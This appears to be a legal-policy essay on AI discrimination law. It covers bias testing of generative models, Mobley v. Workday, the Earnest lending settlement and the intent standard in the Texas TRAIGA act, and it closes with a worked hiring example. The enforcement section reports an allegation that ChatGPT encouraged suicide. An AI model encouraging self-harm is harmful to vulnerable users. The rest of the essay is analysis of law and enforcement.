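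Testing for discrimination is harder with language models than with ordinary scoring software. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can perform equally well for every group on a standard fairness test and still lead to the selection of fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than white ones. It also found that results can change over a conversation of several turns or when a user adjusts the model's settings. A legal duty to test would achieve little if companies could meet it with a test that misses such disparities.

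### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. Some rejections came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which his lawyers argue could have stood in for his race.

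Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claims to go ahead. Without the disparate-impact claims, the core of the suit would have ended. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly given it the job of advancing and rejecting candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). A developer that is not the employer can therefore face a discrimination claim under existing law.

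Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the employer's requirements and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". That is a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it does not settle a claim of disparate impact, because a model can penalize a trait that correlates with a protected one without any information about the protected trait itself.

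On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed people over 40 to join Mobley's age claim as a group. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she identified the central issue as whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on older applicants. At that stage Mobley needed little more than plausible allegations. He also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics assessments, while Workday says it only connects customers to outside products. The three features now in dispute, which go by Workday's own names, match résumés, rank applications and search among past applicants, so the findings about pymetrics are not proof against them.

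In June 2026 a federal judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove a disparity without seeing the company's own tests for one. Their claims under California law survived later that month. In July, Workday failed to get an immediate appeal on whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that applicants cannot.

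The plaintiffs asked on 14 September to bring race, sex, age and disability claims on behalf of nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that no evidence shows its AI features ever scored most of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and could not analyze age because the data did not include it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports a further argument, that applicants described the same outcomes at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections whatever the software did. Only a comparison of rejection rates could show whether the software made a difference.

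Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. After nearly four years, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts reached a result sooner because its attorney general could investigate the company directly. On 10 July 2025, Andrea Joy Campbell announced that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, would pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025), Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that its AI models would disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The models helped decide who got a loan and on what terms, including the price.

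One allegation, a clear example of a stand-in, was that Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended. Lenders have an obvious interest in defaults, but this measure penalized applicants for defaults by other students at their college, and Campbell's office said it penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more heavily.

Another allegation fits the argument less well. Earnest used "knockout rules" that automatically rejected applicants, and Goodwin's *Massachusetts Attorney General Settles with Student Loan Lender for Unlawful Practices* (2025) notes that one was based on immigration status. A company that writes such a rule knows whom it is excluding, even if it has no hostility toward them. The state's complaint about the models, by contrast, was that Earnest had not tested them for fair outcomes before using them.

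Earnest agreed to test its lending for fairness every year, stop using certain variables, and report to the attorney general, according to the National Law Review. Capriglione had proposed similar obligations in HB 1709 for every company with a high-risk system. In Massachusetts they apply to one lender, which had used such models since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). The case ended in a formal assurance from the company rather than a court order, so no judge tested the state's evidence or legal theory.

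### Whether existing law is enough

Critics of the early Texas bills, such as Adam Thierer, argued that discrimination is already illegal. They had a point, since the Workday and Earnest cases show that people can challenge unintended discrimination by AI under laws that long predate its use in hiring or lending. Anton Dahbura, an AI researcher at Johns Hopkins University who is neutral on whether to regulate the technology, told The Texas Tribune that he would hold people accountable for harm regardless of the tools they used.

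But a law can forbid a harm without requiring anyone to check for it. A rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection. Finding a disparity requires comparing hundreds of applicants by group, and the employer or the vendor has those records. Black applicants for the affected pymetrics positions could not have discovered the pattern, which came to light only because the company chose to share its data. Solomon and Frerick add that most vendors treat their systems as trade secrets, and that courts often demand proof before plaintiffs can get the documents that might provide it.

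Public enforcement is also sparse. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) searched legal databases and government websites and found 15 American enforcement actions and lawsuits that met their criteria. In one, Allstate customers in Texas and Florida said the insurer's automated credit scoring led to unfairly high premiums for minorities. The search would have missed confidential settlements, and the number could also be low because discrimination is rare, though the pymetrics results make that less plausible. Federal help has become scarcer too. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination laws, supported Mobley early in his case but later deleted the AI guidance it had cited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim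 Class Action* (2025).

This is the best argument for the impact assessments in HB 1709, though it does not show that every report and policy in the bill was justified. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers often decide for themselves that the law does not cover them. The city's guidance also appears to let auditors pool data from several employers, which hid the disparities at pymetrics. And a company that finds a gap may simply equalize its results by race or sex, as critics who raise equal protection objections fear. The evidence is stronger for a narrower duty to test each high-stakes use separately and keep the results than for HB 1709 as a whole.

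### Supporters' reactions to the Texas bills

Consumer Reports, the product-testing and advocacy organization, welcomed the October 2024 draft. In its *Statement on the unveiling of a draft Texas artificial intelligence bill*, policy analyst Grace Gedye praised Capriglione for taking on "the critical issue of algorithmic discrimination". She also wanted a stronger bill that gave consumers better information and firmer rights when AI helps to decide whether they get a loan or an apartment, or what they pay for insurance. The rewrite weakened the bill instead. Scott Babwah Brennen criticized the rewrite over AI safety in general, not disparate impact specifically.

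Some advocates still welcomed the weaker bill. Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, told The Texas Tribune that he liked its focus on "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios". That description fits the bans on social scoring by government and on AI that encourages self-harm, but it fits the discrimination section less well, because a biased loan model does real harm even if nobody intended the bias.

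David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, testified in favor of the bill for other reasons. He said it set clear boundaries on what AI should not do and aimed for "compliance rather than punishment". He and Welch disagreed most sharply about the ban on private lawsuits. Welch said such laws often amount to "nice words and sentiments" unless citizens can sue, while Dunmoyer thought companies needed protection from "a litigious hellscape".

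## What the Texas intent test would catch, and who enforces it

The discrimination ban in the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) would catch a company that sets out to exclude a protected group and leaves evidence of its intent. It would miss most of the cases that worried supporters of the earlier bills, in which a model disadvantages people without anyone intending it to. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and no discrimination case has become public since it took effect on 1 January 2026.

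### The wording of section 552.056

Section 552.056 forbids only discrimination that another state or federal law already prohibits. Political opinion is generally not a protected trait in private employment, so an employer could use a model to reject applicants for their politics without violating the section.

The Texas ban widens the range of possible defendants. It applies to any "person" who develops or deploys an AI system, while civil rights law mostly regulates employers, landlords and lenders. A vendor that built a résumé screener to reject older applicants could therefore be liable in its own right. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the plaintiffs had to argue that the vendor was acting as its customers' agent.

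Insurers are exempt when they provide insurance services if they are subject to the statutes on unfair discrimination or deceptive practices in insurance. The definition of an insurer includes companies that develop AI for insurers, though a developer that no insurance statute regulates may not qualify for the exemption. The Act still covers an insurer's hiring.

The clause on federally insured banks is looser. It treats a bank as complying with the section if the bank complies with all federal and state banking laws, and it is not limited to banking services. A bank that used a hiring model to reject women could therefore argue that it had not violated section 552.056 because it had broken no banking law. Title VII would still apply. The clause does not cover lenders without federal deposit insurance.

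### Unequal results as evidence of intent

A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to prove intent, but the state can use it as part of its case, as plaintiffs in constitutional cases have done for decades.

The Supreme Court set out the usual method for proving discriminatory intent in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated low- and moderate-income housing. The Court held that a racially unequal effect is rarely enough to prove intent but can be "an important starting point". Judges should also look at the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, any departure from the usual procedures or criteria, and what the decision-makers said at the time. The developer lost, partly because the village had long zoned the land for single-family homes and had followed its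 normal procedure.

Investigators applying the method to a hiring model would ask whether the company skipped its usual checks, ignored its engineers' advice, or moved the passing score after seeing who had passed.

*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) shows how much the state would have to prove. Massachusetts ranked qualified veterans ahead of everyone else for civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Legislators knew that the preference would keep women out of the best posts. The Supreme Court upheld it anyway, ruling that intent means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group and not merely "in spite of" that harm. The Court added that when the harm is inevitable, courts can strongly infer that the decision-makers wanted it, but the inference fails if a legitimate purpose explains the policy.

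Both cases concerned governments and the Constitution, so a Texas court could read section 552.056 differently. But it would probably draw on them, because the section's wording is so close to the Supreme Court's rule.

An article in the National Law Review advises employers that regulators may infer a violation if a company keeps using a tool after credible signs of bias. Its example is a performance-scoring tool that repeated internal audits have found to downgrade a protected group. Under *Feeney*, however, knowing about the harm is not enough to establish intent. The inference would be much stronger if the company could not explain why it had refused to switch to a fairer tool that worked just as well and cost no more.

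### A worked example

Suppose a Texas logistics company with 2,000 employees buys a model to screen applicants for office jobs and interviews only the people who pass. The model passes 200 of 400 men (50%) and 90 of 300 women (30%). The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the four-fifths guideline. At the men's rate, 150 women would have passed. The gap is more than five standard deviations from what chance would produce, and courts usually treat two or three as significant.

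The model penalizes career breaks, which more women than men have taken and which are unrelated to performance in these jobs. The outcome under each law depends on what the company knew and why it acted.

| Law | Nobody looked at results by sex | The company knew, and kept the model to save money | The company kept the model because it screened out women |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 draft | Probable breach of duty | Breach | Breach |
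| HB 1709 | Probable breach of duty | Breach | Breach |
| TRAIGA | No violation | Probably no violation | Probably a violation |
| Title VII and Texas Labor Code chapter 21 | Unlawful unless justified | Unlawful unless justified | Unlawful, with damages available |

Capriglione's October draft would have required the company to assess the model for foreseeable risks of discrimination. Sex bias is an obvious risk in hiring software, so a company that never compared pass rates would have struggled to show reasonable care. Once the company discovered the problem, it would have had to suspend the model and notify the authorities and the affected applicants. HB 1709 would have had much the same result, because a score that decides who gets an interview easily counts as a substantial factor.

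Under existing employment law, the rejected women have a strong disparate impact claim because the employer cannot show that penalizing career breaks is related to the job. They could win back pay and an order to change the practice. Federal law allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination and caps them at $300,000 per person for the largest employers.

Now suppose an analyst reports the gap and the head of hiring replies by email that the company should keep the model because it screens out women. This is intent in the *Feeney* sense, and the women can add a disparate treatment claim.

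Even then, the company could argue about timing. TRAIGA forbids deploying a system with the intent to discriminate, and this company deployed the model before anyone had that intent. The act does not define "deploy". If the word means only putting a system into service, the intent shown in the email came too late to violate the act. If it includes continued use, the prohibition applies. The second reading is more plausible, because the act provides daily penalties for a continued violation and must be construed broadly.

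The email also shows how much proof of intent can depend on what people write down. If the head of hiring had renewed the contract and said nothing, the women would have suffered the same harm, but the attorney general would have had to rely on circumstantial evidence.

### What the act leaves alone

The clause on disparate impact begins "For purposes of this section", so it does not change any other law. *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* (Ackie, Flores and colleagues, 2025), a note by the employment law firm Littler, correctly says that the act eliminates disparate impact as a theory "under the Act". It later says the act does so "in the AI context", which is too broad. An employer that relied on the broader statement could lose a Title VII case.

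Chapter 21 of the Texas Labor Code also allows disparate impact claims in employment, on terms much like those of Title VII. An applicant has 180 days to complain to the Texas Workforce Commission, or 300 days to complain to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Those deadlines are short for someone who may not know that software made the decision.

The leading disparate impact case in housing is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which a Dallas nonprofit accused the state of steering tax credits for low-income housing toward Black neighborhoods and away from white suburbs. The department had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units for non-elderly tenants in areas that were less than 10% white, against 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. The Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in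 housing by 5 to 4 but required plaintiffs to tie the disparity to a particular policy. The nonprofit failed to do so when the case went back to the trial court, and it lost in 2016. A landlord's screening model might be easier to challenge because it is a specific practice, and a plaintiff who can get the data can measure its effects.

The federal government has largely stopped helping with disparate impact claims since Executive Order 14281. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. The Justice Department repealed its impact rules for recipients of federal funds that December. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the impact test from its lending rules in November 2025, and the housing department proposed a similar change to its own rules in January 2026. A worker whose charge the EEOC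 closes can still go to court, but has to pay for the investigation or find a lawyer who will.

The act also overrides every local rule on the use of AI, so Austin or Dallas could not require bias audits of hiring software as New York City does. But the legislature did impose similar duties on government through another 2025 law, SB 1964, which requires state agencies and local governments to carry out impact assessments of their own AI systems, as Ackie and colleagues describe.

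### From complaint to penalty

The attorney general must maintain a web page for complaints about violations. After receiving a complaint there, the office may issue a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over information before any lawsuit. The office can ask for high-level descriptions of the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, the type of training data, performance metrics, known limitations, and safeguards after deployment.

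These questions would have suited HB 1709, which would have required companies to document most of the answers, but they are less useful for proving intent. A description of the logistics company's model would reveal nothing about the email, which the state could demand only under a catch-all for other "reasonably necessary" documents. Because the act does not require companies to test for bias, many will have no results by group to hand over. The courts may still be receptive to such demands. Kelley Drye's *AG Watch* (2026) reports that the Texas Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's power to issue them under a different statute, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

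If the attorney general finds a violation, the office must notify the company in writing and wait 60 days. It cannot sue if, in that time, the company cures the violation, documents how it did so, and changes its internal policies to prevent another. The logistics company could presumably avoid a suit by dropping the model and promising to screen fairly, which would do nothing for the 210 women it had already rejected.

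It is unclear whether a company can cure intentional discrimination at all. The act sets separate penalties for curable and uncurable violations but does not explain how to tell them apart:

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable but not cured, or a broken promise to the attorney general | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 each |
| Continued | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

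Thirty days of continued use would cost the company between $60,000 and $1.2 million. The other penalties depend on what counts as one violation. Since the act forbids deploying a system, a court may well count one deployment as one violation. If it counted each rejected woman separately, even the lowest penalty would add up to $2.1 million. Either way, the state would keep the money. It can also ask a court to order the company to stop, and if the company needs a state license, its licensing agency can impose further sanctions.

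A company is not liable if someone else misuses its system, which protects a vendor whose customer uses the system to discriminate. It is also not liable for a violation it discovers through feedback, its own testing, or an internal review under a recognized framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. This second defense gives companies a reason to test their systems. An intent standard might otherwise discourage testing, because a company that doesn't test has no knowledge of violations that could be used against it.

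The testing defense does not expressly require a company to fix what it finds. The logistics company probably could not use this defense, though. Its analyst found only a disparity, and the violation began when the head of hiring decided to keep the model because of that disparity. The act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, although the discrimination section no longer contains a duty of care. The presumption looks like a remnant of HB 1709.

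### Whether a job applicant can complain

The complaint page is for a "consumer", which the act defines as a Texas resident acting "only in an individual or household context". The definition excludes anyone acting in an employment context. Law firms disagree about what this means for hiring.

Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* concludes that employment uses "are not subject to TRAIGA". That cannot be right for the discrimination section, which applies to any person who develops or deploys a system and does not use the word "consumer". The Texas Lawbook says employers would be mistaken to rely on the act's definition of "consumer" alone, because the ban covers hiring, performance management and workforce planning. Duane Morris' *Texas New AI Law Is Now in Effect* also says the act covers applicant tracking systems, but notes that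 most of the act's consumer-facing obligations do not directly apply to employers.

Whether a job applicant has the right to complain is a harder question, because the legislature did use the word "consumer" in that provision. On a plain reading, an applicant is acting in an employment context, which the definition of "consumer" excludes, and so cannot use the complaint page. The applicant's best reply is that they are not yet an employee. Capriglione used the same exclusion in HB 1709, a bill that expressly covered decisions about a consumer's access to employment, so he must have thought an applicant could be a consumer.

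An applicant's spouse might qualify to complain instead, because the act does not require the person complaining to be the victim. The legislature also created a second complaint page through SB 1964. According to the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2025), any "person" can use it to report an AI system that unlawfully harms their "financial livelihood", which fits a rejected applicant well. But those complaints go to the state's Department of Information Resources, and TRAIGA authorizes an investigative demand only after a complaint on the act's own page. The attorney general could still act on other evidence, such as an email leaked by an employee.

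### Three readings of the enacted law

Business lawyers mostly tell their clients that the act requires little of them. Ackie and colleagues find that it places very little of the compliance burden on private employers, and McGinnis and Carter (2025) describe "minimal private-sector burdens" in *Unique Aspects Of Texas Approach To AI Regulation*. They are largely right about discrimination, since a company that already complies with civil rights law has nothing new to do.

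Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* objects that the act still expands government. The group, which favors limited regulation, had urged legislators to vote against the bill unless it was substantially amended. It cites recurring costs of more than $10 million a year after the first two years, much of it for a new advisory council and enforcement, and warns that new AI rules may duplicate existing protections. The warning about duplication is strong for section 552.056, which requires a violation of some other law. The group's warnings about paperwork that favors large companies apply much better to HB 1709 than to the enacted discrimination section, which requires no paperwork.

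The Texas Civil Justice League, a business group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, worries instead that the act leaves too much to case-by-case litigation. The ban on private suits removes most of that risk. The remaining risk comes from undefined terms, such as "intent", "deploy" and "curable", which courts can clarify only if an attorney general brings cases.

### Enforcement under Paxton and Johnson

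Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general during the act's first year, sued many technology companies but used other laws to do so. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes a burst of such cases in May, including one against Netflix. According to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026), Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October over harm to children and other users, and asked the court to appoint an evaluator to approve new models.

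Both counts in that suit rest on the state's consumer protection and child safety statutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Paxton did not sue under TRAIGA, even though he accused ChatGPT of encouraging suicide and TRAIGA has a section on AI that encourages self-harm. He did not explain his choice, but that section, like the one on discrimination, requires intent, and the older consumer law also lets him avoid the 60-day wait.

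In November, Texans elected Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator from Dallas, to succeed Ken Paxton as attorney general. Johnson beat the Republican Mayes Middleton by more than five points and takes office in January 2027. He is the first Democrat to win the post since 1994, according to Klibanoff's *Texas Republicans built the attorney general’s office into a conservative machine* (2026). Johnson listed consumer protection and antitrust enforcement among his most urgent priorities in The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026).

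Johnson has shown more interest in AI in the workplace than Paxton did. His *S.B. No. 2991* (2025) proposed rules for employers that use automated tools to assess job applicants, but it did not pass. During the campaign he promised to spend his first 30 days auditing Texas law for gaps in the protection of workers. Fisher Phillips' *Texas AG Candidate Wants to Reshape Workplace AI Rules* (2026) reports that he named two gaps in TRAIGA: it does not address the use of AI to manipulate wage bargaining, and it does not require employers to disclose that they used AI to help decide whom to dismiss. Neither gap concerns the intent test, but a disclosure rule would still help people with impact claims under other laws, because they would know that AI was used in the decision.

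As attorney general, Johnson could send more investigative demands and argue that a company's continued use of a tool it knows to be biased is evidence of intent. He would need the legislature to make disparate impact a violation of the act. In August, Fisher Phillips expected Republicans to keep both chambers and business groups to sue if Johnson pushed the existing law too far. The new governor has pledged more regulation of industry, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*, which makes a veto of a stricter bill less likely. No bill to change the intent test was publicly known by early December, about a month before the 2027 session opens.
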